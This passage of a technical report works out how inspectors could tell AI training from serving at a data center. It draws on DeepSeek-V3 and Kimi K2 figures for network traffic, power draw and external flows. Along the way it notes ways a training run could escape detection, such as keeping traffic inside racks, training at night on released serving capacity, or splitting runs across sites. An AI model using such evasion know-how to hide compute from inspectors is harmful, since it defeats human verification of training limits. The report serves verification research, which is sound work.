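| Tensor parallelism | None | 4 chips in 2024, none listed in 2025 | 4 chips in 2024, none listed in 2025 |

The two descriptions give different sizes for the decode group, probably because DeepSeek changed its layout. The later figure of 144 chips is consistent with the rest of that description, in which 256 routed experts and 32 spare copies of the busiest ones make 288, or two per chip.

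In 2024 DeepSeek used tensor parallelism to serve V3 but not to train it, because the H800's slower links made it inefficient for training. An inspector who took tensor-parallel traffic as a sign of training would have mistaken each workload for the other.

### What gradient synchronization adds to the network

Suppose N chips each hold a gradient of size S and all of them need the sum. In a ring all-reduce, each chip cuts its gradient into N equal pieces and always sends to the same neighbor. In the first round every chip sends one piece, and the neighbor adds its own values to it. After N − 1 rounds, each chip holds one piece that includes the values from all N chips. This half of the operation is called a reduce-scatter. In the other half, the all-gather, the chips pass the finished pieces around the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them. Each chip has then sent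 2(N − 1) pieces of size S/N:

data sent per chip = 2 × (N − 1)/N × S

With two chips, each sends S. With many chips, each sends almost 2S, and adding more hardly changes the amount.

In DeepSeek-V3, about 654 billion weights belong to routed experts and about 17 billion to everything else. An average stage has 1.07 billion of those other weights. DeepSeek stores each gradient in four bytes, so the gradients for these weights take up 4.3 GB. All 128 chips in the stage hold a copy of these weights, so each chip sends 2 × 127/128 × 4.3, or about 8.5 GB, per training step. Each chip also holds about 639 million expert weights, with 2.6 GB of gradients. Only one other chip in the stage has the same experts, so each chip sends another 2 × 1/2 × 2.6, or 2.6 GB, per step.

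The total is about 11 GB per chip per step. DeepSeek's pipeline method stores a second copy of the model's weights, which would raise the total to about 25 GB if the chips synchronize both copies the same way.

DeepSeek uses the two halves of the operation, the reduce-scatter and the all-gather, separately. Its method, ZeRO-1, divides the optimizer's stored numbers among the chips that hold the same weights. After the reduce-scatter, each chip updates only its own piece of the weights, and the all-gather then distributes the updated weights instead of summed gradients. If the chips send those weights at two bytes each, the all-gather moves half as much data.

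### Expert traffic is much larger and occurs in both uses

Each token's intermediate result in DeepSeek-V3 is a list of 7,168 numbers. An operation called dispatch sends this list to the chips that hold the token's chosen experts, and another called combine returns the results. Both are all-to-all exchanges. *HybridEP* (2025) uses a simple model of the volume, in which a chip that spreads data of size D evenly over G chips, including itself, sends D × (G − 1)/G to the others.

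During training, DeepSeek limits each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the network once per server, and the chips inside the server then pass it on to one another. Dispatch uses one byte per number and combine uses two, and both happen again in the backward pass. The traffic per token is therefore at most

7,168 × (1 + 2) bytes × 4 servers × 2 passes × 58 layers ≈ 10 MB

Each training step covers 62.9 million tokens, so the expert traffic is about 307 GB per chip, or 12 to 28 times as much as gradient synchronization. The actual expert traffic is somewhat lower because some tokens use experts on their own server.

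In decode, the chips send each token directly to its eight routed experts, and there is no backward pass. The traffic is 10 MB per token, which happens to match training, where each token goes to four servers in both the forward and backward passes. DeepSeek reported about 14,800 output tokens a second per server, which means about 18 GB of traffic a second for each chip. In prefill, a token goes to at most three other servers, or 3.7 MB per token, but the chips process more tokens.

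| Calculated traffic sent per chip | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert dispatch and combine | Up to 15 GB/s | Up to 15 GB/s | About 18 GB/s |
| Gradients and updated weights | 0.6–1.2 GB/s | None | None |
| KV cache passed to decode machines | None | About 0.6 GB/s | None |

Each chip's network card can send 50 GB a second, and all three activities use roughly a third of that. An inspector who measured only the volume of traffic per chip would find almost no difference between training and serving. The number format doesn't distinguish them either, because DeepSeek uses the same precision for dispatch and combine in serving as in training.

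Scher and Thiergart estimated a far larger gap between training and serving, but only for the traffic into and out of a group of 128 chips that holds a complete copy of Llama 3.1 405B. The model has no routed experts, and a copy used for serving needs only text from outside the group.

DeepSeek's serving system wouldn't work under the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart propose around groups of chips to prevent large training runs. A 32-chip prefill group would fit inside the boundary, but a 144-chip decode group would not, so its expert traffic would have to cross. The KV cache would also have to cross, at around 80 GB a second for 128 prefill chips, while Scher and Thiergart allow 85 KB a second for text. To allow this system, inspectors would have to draw the boundary around a prefill group and a decode group together, and the chips inside could then also run a substantial training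 job.

### Timing and overlap

Zhao and colleagues measured 19.9 seconds per training step. For 14 of those seconds, the chips run forward and backward passes at the same time. The pipeline fills before that period and drains after it, with about two seconds of idle time in total, and the optimizer update takes 0.29 seconds. Each step is at least ten times longer than Kimpson and colleagues assumed in their simulations of power detection.

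DeepSeek overlaps the expert traffic with computation, so the traffic doesn't arrive in distinct bursts. Its pipeline software pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another. While the chips calculate for one batch, they send the other's data, using 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, both the expert traffic and the transfers between pipeline stages can happen entirely during computation. A tap should therefore register a repeating cycle of 14 seconds of fairly steady traffic followed by several seconds of thinner traffic.

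Software can spread out gradient traffic in a similar way. The backward pass finishes the last layers first, so the chips can start to combine those gradients while they are still working on earlier layers. During DeepSeek's 0.29-second update, each chip could send about 12 GB at the speed its network card achieves in practice. That is just enough for the lower estimate of 11 GB, but an exchange of 25 GB would have to begin before the update. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that data-parallel traffic is large but often overlaps well with other work. An inspector might therefore see no sharp burst of gradient traffic at the end of each step.

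Serving also overlaps communication with computation. In prefill, DeepSeek splits the requests into two batches and sends one batch's data while computing the other. In decode, it does the same with a five-stage schedule.

Serving also produces synchronized, repeating traffic. The chips in a decode group can't work independently, because each needs experts that the others hold. vLLM-Ascend's *多节点分布式处理(DeepSeek)*, the manual for a version of the serving program vLLM that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, explains that all of them must go through the layers in step. A chip without any requests runs an empty pass so that the others can continue. At the speeds DeepSeek reported, a decode group would repeat its cycle roughly 10 to 20 times a second, with two all-to-all exchanges in each of 58 layers. Synchronized traffic among more than a hundred chips therefore doesn't by itself indicate training,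 although a cycle of seconds instead of milliseconds points toward it.

### Message size and type of operation

Message size distinguishes decode from training, but not prefill from training. Decode messages are small because decode works on few tokens at a time. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, each chip handles 32 tokens per exchange. If those tokens spread evenly over 144 chips, each chip sends about 13 KB to each of the others during dispatch. Their tests of the communication software used 4,096 tokens per chip, the length of one training sequence. With that many tokens, each chip in the training layout would send about 15 MB to each server, over a thousand times as much. A prefill group with the same number of tokens would send up to 29 MB per server.

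An inspector can't rely on the type of operation either, because tensor parallelism requires an all-reduce in both training and serving to sum the chips' partial results for each layer. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026), a simulation study, gives the usual order within a layer that combines tensor and expert parallelism: a tensor-parallel operation, expert dispatch, the experts' computation, combine, and another tensor-parallel operation. *Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) models and measures how these operations vary with model size and layout during inference.

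The two halves of the ring all-reduce also occur in serving. According to *INC-MoE* (2026), vLLM has a mode in which chips exchange expert data through a ring all-gather and a ring reduce-scatter. *INC-MoE* used this mode as the baseline for its method, serving a small model on four accelerators that stood in for four servers. A tap on the links between the accelerators would have recorded the same pattern of neighbor-to-neighbor transfers that gradient synchronization produces.

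The operations differ in how much data they move and how often. In a model as wide as DeepSeek-V3, a tensor-parallel all-reduce would combine about 0.5 MB for 32 tokens and 59 MB for 4,096 tokens, and the chips would repeat it in every layer. Gradient synchronization combines several gigabytes per chip, once per training step. Software may send the gradients in smaller portions, so an inspector would need to add up the traffic over a whole step.

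### KV-cache transfers

When prefill and decode run on different machines, the prefill machines must hand over each prompt's KV cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes each:

576 × 2 bytes × 61 layers = 70,272 bytes per token

A prompt of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, therefore produces a cache of 7 GB. One network card sending 40 GB a second would need about 0.18 seconds to send it. Most models need a larger cache because they don't compress it as DeepSeek does. Zhao and colleagues give 516,096 bytes per token for Llama 3.1 405B, so the same prompt would produce 52 GB.

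When DeepSeek-V3 is served, a prefill machine sends gigabytes to a decode machine and receives almost nothing back. During training, gradient exchange is balanced, since in a ring each chip receives as much as it sends. Transfers between pipeline stages are also balanced, because intermediate results travel forward and gradients of similar size travel back. A lasting one-way flow from one set of servers to another is therefore good evidence of serving. The volume of that flow also varies with the length of users' prompts, whereas the volume of gradients is the same at every training step.

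The one-way flow of KV cache is absent when an operator runs prefill and decode on the same machines. Reinforcement learning can produce another one-way flow, when training chips send new weights to the chips that generate text. At DeepSeek, KV-cache traffic is only about 4% as large as the prefill group's expert traffic. An inspector would have to separate the two by destination, since expert traffic stays within the group of 32 chips while the cache leaves it.

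Traffic to storage is more ambiguous, because heavy reading could mean either a training job loading data or a serving system fetching the caches of earlier conversations. DeepSeek's *open infra index* lists training data, checkpoints and stored KV caches among the uses of a single file system, which can deliver more than 40 GB a second to one server during cache lookups. Each server in the training cluster has a separate network card for storage, so an inspector could tap that traffic alone. Regular bursts of writing across all servers at once would still point to checkpoints, and so to training.

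### Does training link more chips than serving?

The most promising difference between training and serving is how many machines communicate as a group. In training the group should include the whole job, but in serving it should include only a replica or a serving group. DeepSeek's layout only partly supports this.

An inspector would find many smaller gradient exchanges rather than one large all-reduce across all 2,048 chips. The routed experts hold 97% of the weights, and each chip exchanges gradients for those weights with only one other chip in its stage, or with three other chips if the second copy of the weights is included. The 128 chips of a stage exchange the remaining gradients among themselves, or 256 chips do with the second copy.

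However, the groups overlap, because each chip belongs to an expert group, a gradient group and a pipeline. Together these connect every chip in the job. DeepSeek also limits the overall size of the gradient at each step. This is usually done by collecting one number from every chip, so no chip can finish its update until all the others have sent theirs. These messages are tiny, but they keep all 2,048 chips on the same 20-second cycle.

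To look for such a job, an inspector could record which servers exchange data over a few minutes and draw a link between each pair that does. In training, all 256 servers would form one connected network. In serving, each prefill group of 4 servers and each decode group of 18 would form a separate network if KV-cache transfers did not connect them. If every prefill group can send to every decode group, the whole serving fleet also becomes one connected network.

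Two further checks would distinguish training from serving. The inspector could first leave out the one-way transfers, which would split the serving fleet into its groups again but leave the training job connected. The inspector could then check whether the groups speed up and slow down together. Every part of a training job slows down at the end of each step, but two decode groups serve different requests, so there is no reason for their activity to rise and fall together.

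The regularity of traffic could also help distinguish training from serving. *RailWave* (2026) describes expert traffic as irregular because the model's choice of experts determines which machines take part and how much they send. Gradient traffic runs between the same machines in the same volume at every step. Zhao and colleagues report that data-parallel traffic has so little randomness that several streams often end up on the same network link and congest it. DeepSeek balances the load among experts in both training and serving, which reduces the irregularity of expert traffic but can't remove it.

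Group size is more useful for detecting large training runs than small ones. A serving group can have 320 chips, so an inspector could treat only larger groups as suspicious based on size. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 320 chips would need about 90 days to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 22 hours to reach 10^22. A fine-tuning job on 64 chips would form a smaller group than DeepSeek's decode service.

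No one has tested any of this directly. DeepSeek's documents describe how the chips communicate, but an inspector would need labelled recordings from training and serving clusters to measure detection and false-alarm rates.

### What a tap can register

Most of these checks work on encrypted traffic, because a tap can normally still record each packet's sender, receiver, size and timing. From these the inspector can work out which machines communicate as a group, the timing pattern of their traffic and the direction of each flow. Encryption hides whether the data are gradients, weights or tokens' intermediate results, and which operation the software has called. Training and serving share most of those operations, so knowing which one was called would be of limited help in telling the two apart.

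The number of taps an inspector needs depends on the network's design. DeepSeek's training network has eight separate planes, each connecting one chip from every server. In training and prefill, a token that moves to another server goes first to the chip in the same position there, so it stays on its plane. An inspector could therefore learn which servers exchange tokens by tapping a single plane, which has 256 chip connections, instead of all eight, which have 2,048. That plane would carry about an eighth of the total traffic if the load is balanced.

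Taps on the network between servers don't capture traffic inside a server. An H800 can send about 160 GB a second to other chips in its server and 40 GB a second outside it. A tensor-parallel group of four chips fits inside one server, so the taps would not capture traffic within the group.

More traffic can stay hidden inside newer racks. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack with a combined bandwidth of 130 TB a second, and the company tested serving with experts spread over 32 chips, which fit in one such rack. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the faster links would cut the time for an expert exchange from 121 to 7 microseconds, so operators have a strong reason to keep this traffic inside the rack.

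This could make taps between racks more informative. Without expert traffic between racks, a serving fleet would mainly send KV caches, if it splits prefill from decode, while a training job on many racks would still have to exchange gradients. By the calculations for DeepSeek-V3, the two flows would be similar in volume, at around 1 GB a second per chip, but the KV caches would travel in one direction, while the gradient traffic would be balanced in both directions and repeat with each step. A training job that fits in one rack would not appear on these taps, and 72 chips could reach 10^22 FLOP in about four days even at the speed of an H100.

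### Wider serving groups and looser training jobs

Other organizations have since reproduced DeepSeek's way of serving. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports measured speeds of 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per server, in a test on 12 servers with eight H100s each. If each output token causes 10 MB of expert traffic, as in DeepSeek's own layout, each decode chip would have sent about 28 GB a second, more than the calculated traffic of a chip in training. The vLLM team measured 2,200 tokens a second per H200 with experts spread over several servers, for which the same calculation gives about 22 GB a second.

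*SigmaTrace* (2026) comes closer to what an inspector would need. The team's tool attributes network traffic to servers, chips and individual connections. They used it to map the traffic between four servers with 16 H200s while they served an updated DeepSeek-V3, leaving out the traffic from starting the system and distributing the weights. The team notes that chips with equal numbers of tokens may send different amounts of data, because prompts differ in length and the servers' network cards are arranged differently. A serving group can therefore look uneven even when its scheduler balances the requests. The experiment covered one serving group and no training, so it can't show how well such a map would distinguish training from serving.

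Operators can also move weights between machines during ordinary expert computation. *HybridEP* proposes this for models spread over several data centers, where the links are slow. Some chips fetch copies of the experts through an all-gather and process tokens locally, instead of sending all tokens to the experts. Weight-sized transfers then no longer happen only at the end of a training step.

Training, by contrast, has been moving toward less communication between groups of chips. If groups train separately for many steps and combine their results only occasionally, each group looks like a smaller job most of the time. In DeepSeek's layout, one copy of the model occupies 1,024 chips, still many more than a serving group uses. Other layouts could need fewer. At 14 bytes per weight, DeepSeek-V3's training state takes up 9.4 TB, which would fill the memory of about 120 H800s before any working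 data is added. That is close to the 144 chips in DeepSeek's decode group.

Scher and Thiergart consider distributed training one of the main difficulties in verifying a limit on large runs. They warn that several data centers with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. A site that trains for many steps on its own still repeats the slow training cycle, so taps inside it could detect the training. To determine the size of the whole run, inspectors would also have to compare records from different sites and look for weights or gradients traveling between them.

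## User traffic during one day of DeepSeek's service

A data center's traffic with the outside world, called north-south traffic, usually leaves the site through a handful of cables, so an inspector needs fewer taps to record it than to record the traffic between machines. DeepSeek has published enough about one day of its public service to estimate how much north-south traffic a large text service produces. From noon on 27 February 2025 to noon on 28 February, China time, DeepSeek counted 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens from its website, its app and its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests. The service's two models, V3 and R1, ran on 226.75 servers on average and 278 at the peak, with eight H800 chips in each server.

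DeepSeek measured all of this itself, but the figures are consistent with one another. A server handled about 73,700 input tokens a second in prefill or 14,800 output tokens a second in decode. At those speeds, the day's input would occupy 95.5 servers around the clock and its output would occupy 131.4. Together, these are within 0.1% of the reported average number of servers in use. This agreement makes a misprint unlikely, though DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the same totals.

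The peak of 2,224 chips is slightly more than the 2,048 that trained V3. If each server drew 10.2 kilowatts, the rating of a similar H100 server, the whole service would need 2.8 megawatts. That is well below the 10 megawatts at which satellite surveillance becomes reliable. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the servers were all in one place.

### From tokens to bandwidth

A token of English text averages about four characters, or four bytes. The day's output therefore comes to

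168 × 10^9 tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 62 Mbit/s

and the same calculation gives 225 Mbit/s for the input. Inside the data center, one chip's network card can send 400 Gbit/s. All the text that DeepSeek's users sent and received would take up about 0.07% of that single link.

The real traffic is larger because each piece of text travels with other data. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) analyzed measurements made for 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. Requests took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per input token, close to the simple estimate. Streamed answers, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them, took 398 to 440 bytes per output token because each piece came with its own labels and metadata. At those rates, DeepSeek's input would average 250 to 300 Mbit/s and its output 6.2 to 6.8 Gbit/s.

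The output figure is a hundred times the first estimate but less than 2% of one internal link's capacity. Even a peak ten times higher would fill only a sixth of that link. DeepSeek's message format may be more compact than those in the tests, and a service that returns each answer in one piece avoids most of the overhead.

The input traffic could also have been smaller than calculated. About 56% of DeepSeek's input tokens were cache hits, meaning the system had already processed the same text and kept its KV cache on disk. Cache hits save computation, but Bouazizi points out that the user's software may still resend the text with every new message. If users had sent only the other 44%, the input would have averaged 98 Mbit/s.

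Serving text needs little external network capacity because the chips do so much computation for each byte of output. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the model uses 37 billion weights per token, or about 74 billion operations to produce roughly four bytes. Most of the data generated along the way stays inside the building. By the earlier calculation, one decode chip sends 144 Gbit/s of expert traffic to other chips, more than 20 times the whole service's streamed output.

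A provider generating 17 trillion tokens a day, a hundred times DeepSeek's output, would need 6.2 Gbit/s to send the bare text and 620 to 680 Gbit/s to send it in the streamed format. Two 400 Gbit/s links could carry the average streamed traffic. An inspector therefore can't use the size of a site's external connection to judge how many of its chips are serving text.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

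*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) notes that most services send each token as soon as the model generates it. Someone tapping the connection therefore sees an answer as a long series of small packets, even when the traffic is encrypted.

DeepSeek's service generated each answer at 20 to 22 tokens a second. Dividing its average total output by that speed gives an average of 88,000 to 97,000 answers in progress at once. If the service sends each token separately, a tap on the external link would show tens of thousands of slow streams, each carrying a small message about every 50 milliseconds. The number of streams is better evidence of public use than the total volume, which a few large file transfers could match.

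Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with models from three developers. Each text request had four stages. The computers set up a connection, the user's computer uploaded the prompt, almost no data moved while the model prepared its answer, and the answer arrived in bursts. The timing of the bursts was consistent over Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G, so it comes from the service and not from the user's connection. An inspector at the data center's end should find the same pattern, although the team recorded traffic there only for its own small server.

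Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, trained a classifier on the times, sizes and directions of packets from 60,000 exchanges with ten language models. It identified which model had produced an answer with 97.7% balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rates for the ten models. Guessing would give 10%. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarization and code generation, with 76.7% accuracy.

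These results come from small open models on a single server with two H100s. The team used only 60 different prompts and assumed that an observer could tell where each exchange began and ended. An inspector might use the method to check which model a site is serving. Its detection rate for training is unknown because the recordings include no training runs.

User traffic normally has a daily rhythm as well. DeepSeek describes its load as high by day and low at night. *AI by night* (Chen, 2025) reported that the company was offering API customers discounts of up to 75% between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. The discounts began the day before the 24 hours of published data, so some customers may already have moved work into the night, which would have weakened the daily rhythm.

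A service with few users may have no reliable daily rhythm. *Prism* (2025) reports near-zero correlations between each model's request rates on consecutive days in four production records. Platforms that host many models may receive few requests for each. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) describes a year-long record in which 9,174 models received 6.12 billion requests, an average of about 1,800 per model per day. An inspector should therefore look for a daily rhythm in a site's total traffic and give its absence little weight if the site has few users.

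### Images, video and agents

Text is the smallest output a service can send. In measurements that Bouazizi analyzed, image-generation requests were 0.0075% as large as the responses, so a 100-byte prompt would return an image of about 1.3 MB. Half a million such images would contain as much data as all the bare text DeepSeek's service produced in the day. A ten-second video at 5 Mbit/s would be about 6 MB.

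The ratio of uploads to downloads also depends on what people use the service for, so no single ratio identifies a serving site. *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) reports nearly equal traffic in both directions for basic chat and much more download than upload traffic for generated images. Uploads exceed downloads when users send video for a model to analyze. In one such test, Bouazizi found that requests were about 300 times as large as answers.

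Agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, can turn one instruction into many requests. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a single human prompt to a coding agent led to 24 model prompts in 15 minutes. Agents can also work while their users sleep, which would weaken the daily rhythm of traffic.

How much of an agent's traffic reaches an external tap depends on where the agent runs. In the 3GPP tests, a personal assistant received tasks that averaged 144 bytes. For each task, it uploaded about 176 KB and downloaded 354 KB over the wide-area network as it exchanged data with a model and other services. If the assistant runs on the user's computer, its exchanges with the model cross the data center's external link. If it runs beside the model, those exchanges stay inside the data center, and only the short task, the result and any visits to outside websites cross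 the link.

### Requests, power and the night shift

An inspector can also compare request traffic with the site's power draw. When Wilkins and colleagues measured a single H100 that received an average of one request every four seconds, each major change in power coincided with a change in the number of active requests. The match should be weaker on a saturated chip.

Wilkins and colleagues also simulated a site of 240 servers, using a day of request data from Azure. Power rose and fell with requests over the day, but not in proportion, partly because requests wait in a queue during bursts. The standard deviation of power was 58% of the average for one server and 13% for the whole site. If each server's power had varied independently, the site's figure would have been about 4%, so most of the remaining variation probably came from the daily cycle.

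DeepSeek runs inference on all its servers during peak daytime hours and reassigns some of them to research and training at night. Its external traffic then falls, but the reassigned servers may keep drawing power. At a site that only serves users, request traffic and power should both fall at night.

The capacity released from serving that day could perform more computation than the draft treaty's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. If all 278 servers were available for the full 24 hours, they provided 6,672 server-hours, of which serving used 5,442. The other 1,230 server-hours are 9,840 chip-hours, enough for 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP at the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100. A job that used this capacity every night would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 71 days. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of this time went to training and how much to other research.

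If a data center draws high power while receiving few requests, its chips are doing something other than answering outside users, which could be training or batch inference. An inspector could try to estimate how much power this other work uses by calculating the power needed to serve the requests and subtracting it from the total. Given the timing and length of every request, the power model built by Wilkins and colleagues typically reproduced energy use to within 5% for AI models without routed experts. The error was about 11% for two models that, like DeepSeek-V3, have routed experts.

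An 11% error on DeepSeek's average of 227 servers is 25 servers. The 200 chips in those servers could complete a training run of 10^22 FLOP in a day and a half. The inspector's error would probably be larger than 11%, because they would first have to estimate the number and length of the requests from encrypted traffic.

### External traffic of a training site

Training also produces external traffic, and its volume can be similar to that of a public service. DeepSeek-V3's training text, 14.8 trillion tokens, takes up about 59 TB, and the training run processed about 3.2 million tokens a second. If the run had fetched the text from another site as needed, it would have received about 100 Mbit/s, less than half the calculated volume of the service's prompts. An operator could instead copy all the text in beforehand, which would take 20 minutes on a 400 Gbit/s link, and the run would then need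 no outside data.

Checkpoints are large, but an operator may copy only a few off the site. A daily backup of DeepSeek-V3's full 9.4 TB training state to another site would average 870 Mbit/s over the day, or take about three minutes at 400 Gbit/s. The finished weights, at one byte each, total only 671 GB, about as much as the 672 GB of bare text the service outputs in a day.

Training across two campuses requires far more network capacity than streaming DeepSeek's answers if the campuses combine gradients at every step. If each campus held a complete copy of the model, each would have to send about 1.3 TB every 20 seconds, at two bytes per weight. If they exchanged the same amount only every 100 steps, their average traffic would fall to about the level of the streamed answers.

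| Calculated external flow | Average rate | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to DeepSeek's service | 225–300 Mbit/s in | Many short uploads, more by day |
| Answers from DeepSeek's service | 62 Mbit/s to 6.8 Gbit/s out | Tens of thousands of slow streams |
| Training text fetched during the run | 100 Mbit/s in | A few connections, day and night |
| One full checkpoint copied each day | 870 Mbit/s out | One large transfer |
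| Gradients between two campuses, every step | 540 Gbit/s each way | Balanced, repeating every 20 seconds |
| Gradients between two campuses, every 100 steps | 5.4 Gbit/s each way | Balanced bursts every 33 minutes |

Of the training flows, only gradient exchange at every step stands out by volume alone. The others differ from serving mainly in their pattern. They connect a few fixed addresses and move data in bulk, and there is no reason for them to rise and fall with users' daily activity. A large, balanced exchange with another AI data center is the best external evidence of training. Its absence is only weak evidence against training, because most of the training runs described so far needed only one campus. Private cables may also connect campuses, so an inspector who taps only the internet connection could miss the exchange.

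### Traffic that doesn't match the operator's account

Suppose an operator says that a site serves ten million people a day and that each sends ten text prompts. The site should then handle an average of about 1,160 exchanges a second. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) measured an average of 7,593 bytes for a prompt and its answer together, in tests with open models. At that size, the site's traffic should average about 70 Mbit/s. If the network tap records only a few exchanges a minute, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

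Possible innocent explanations are that another site does most of the serving or that the requests arrive over a cable without a tap. Users' connections may also end at a gateway in another city, which forwards the requests over a few permanent connections. The tap would then record most of the expected traffic volume but not the thousands of separate user connections. An inspector could check this by asking to tap the gateway too.

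An operator can account for low external traffic by saying that the site serves its own staff or runs batch jobs. A job that labels a million documents of 2,000 tokens each would take in about 8 GB and, at 100 tokens per label, send out 0.4 GB. The documents could arrive in one transfer and the labels leave in another, which from outside would look much like a small delivery of training data. External traffic can't confirm or contradict the operator's account in this case. Koopmanschap and Barten propose combining network and power measurements with cameras, on-chip mechanisms and reruns of declared workloads, and an inspector would need some of these additional methods to settle the question.

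Heavy user traffic is good evidence that some of a site's chips are serving, but it doesn't show what the others are doing. At a site with 10,000 H800s, DeepSeek's entire service would use about 1,800 and leave more than 8,000 available for training.

Even the number of serving chips is uncertain. At the speed LMSYS measured on H100s, DeepSeek's output would have needed 87 decode servers instead of 131. A smaller model would need even fewer. The inspector also has to convert bytes into tokens, and the two estimates for DeepSeek's output differ by a factor of 100. For a public service, the inspector can narrow that range by sending prompts as an ordinary customer and measuring how many bytes come back per token.

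## Reinforcement learning runs that spend much of their time generating text

Some training jobs resemble serving because their chips spend most of their time generating text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers or actions (rollouts), a program or another model scores them, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. Developers do this after pretraining, mainly to improve a model's reasoning or teach it to act as an agent. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 256 H800 chips, generating rollouts took 87% of the time, learning from them took 10%, and updating the weights used for generation took 3%.

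### One step of Kimi K2's training

Each step starts with 800 mathematical prompts. The chips form eight groups of 32, and each group holds a complete copy of the model. Together the groups write eight answers to every prompt. The 6,400 answers average 38,959 tokens each, or about 249 million tokens per step. An answer of the maximum length, 98,304 tokens, would take 82 minutes to write at 20 tokens a second, roughly the speed of DeepSeek's public service.

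The system scores finished answers while it is still generating others, so the breakdown has no separate share for scoring. For some tasks, scoring is itself inference. For example, a language model scored the answers when the team trained Qwen2-VL-72B, which takes images as well as text.

The training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. If answer i has the score r(i), its advantage is

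A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the correct ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The chips then compute gradients and update the weights as in other training, which makes tokens from answers with a positive advantage more likely. The new weights go to the software that generates text, and the next step begins.

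Although rollouts take most of the time, they probably account for less than a quarter of the arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations to generate a token and 250 billion to train on one. If Kimi K2 has a similar ratio and learns from each token once, the learning phase does about 77% of the arithmetic in 10% of the time. An inspector who multiplied the job's chip-hours by a typical pretraining speed would overestimate its computation about eightfold. A treaty with a FLOP limit would have to specify whether rollouts count, since generating them doesn't change the model's weights.

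The share of time spent on rollouts varies between jobs. Rollouts took 63% of the time for Qwen2-VL-72B, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model. Qin and colleagues made Kimi K2's rollouts 1.53 times as fast, but rollouts would still take about 81% of the shorter step if the published shares describe the system before that improvement.

### Waiting for the slowest answer

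Kimi K2's job was synchronous, so learning started only after the last rollout had finished. Qin and colleagues describe the resulting delay in most detail for Qwen2-VL-72B, which ran on 128 chips in 16 groups. In one rollout phase under an existing system, the time between the first and last groups finishing was 70% of the phase. Groups were idle for an average of 1,580 seconds, or 37% of the phase, which implies that the phase lasted about 71 minutes. If the phase took up a typical share of the step, the whole step took nearly two hours, including 35 minutes of learning and 7 minutes of updating weights.

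Qin and colleagues give no power readings, but their timings imply a distinctive power pattern. If each chip draws 600 watts while generating and 100 while waiting, the 128 chips would start at 77 kilowatts and fall to 17 after about 50 minutes, when only one group was still working. Power would rise again for learning, dip while the weights were updated, and then return to its starting level. The real decline would be smoother, because a group draws less power once only a few of its answers are unfinished.

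Such a cycle is slow enough to show up in five-minute averages and in the heat leaving a building, unlike the one-second cycle of pretraining. It also differs from continuous serving, where Wang and colleagues found that power keeps swinging between prefill and decode but doesn't return to the chips' idle level. Inference run in synchronized batches could produce the same decline.

Better scheduling shortens the decline. Seer splits long answers into pieces and moves them to less busy groups, which reduced the time spent only on the last 10% of answers by 72–94%. An inspector therefore couldn't count on seeing a long decline at a well-run site.

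The network pattern should also change within each step. During Kimi K2's rollouts, experts exchange data only within each group of 32 chips, as in a serving fleet, though Seer also moves KV caches between groups. During learning, the groups should exchange gradients with one another as a single job. Because learning takes only a tenth of the time, an inspector who recorded a few minutes of traffic would most likely see only generation.

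### Generation and learning side by side

In an asynchronous design, separate chips generate text and train the model at the same time. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software in which the training chips use whichever rollouts are ready, and the generating chips pause only to install new weights. Some rollouts therefore come from an older version of the model, and Qin and colleagues prefer synchronous training because learning from outdated rollouts can harm the result. Even so, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports using asynchronous training for every reinforcement learning stage, and *LlamaRL* (2025), which describes Meta's system, reports a 10.7-fold increase in training throughput for a model with 405 billion weights.

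Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, compared the two designs at the Chinese company Meituan. On 64 H800s, the time per step spent only generating text fell from 14.9 minutes to 1.8, or from 65% of the step to 12%. On 128 chips, the share fell from 73% to 24%. Their system keeps several versions of the weights in use, so a long answer can finish under the version that started it while other chips move on to the next version. Meituan has also used it on 4,096 accelerators to train a model with about 500 billion weights.

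The power pattern of an asynchronous job should be much closer to that of batch inference. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) estimates that each generating chip drew about 600 watts in the training of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each learning chip drew only 130 to 220 watts, because it spent about 75% of its time waiting for rollouts. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the version with 32 billion weights used 20 servers for generation and 8 for learning. With eight H100s per server, the generating chips would have drawn about 96 kilowatts in total and the learning chips about 8 to 14.

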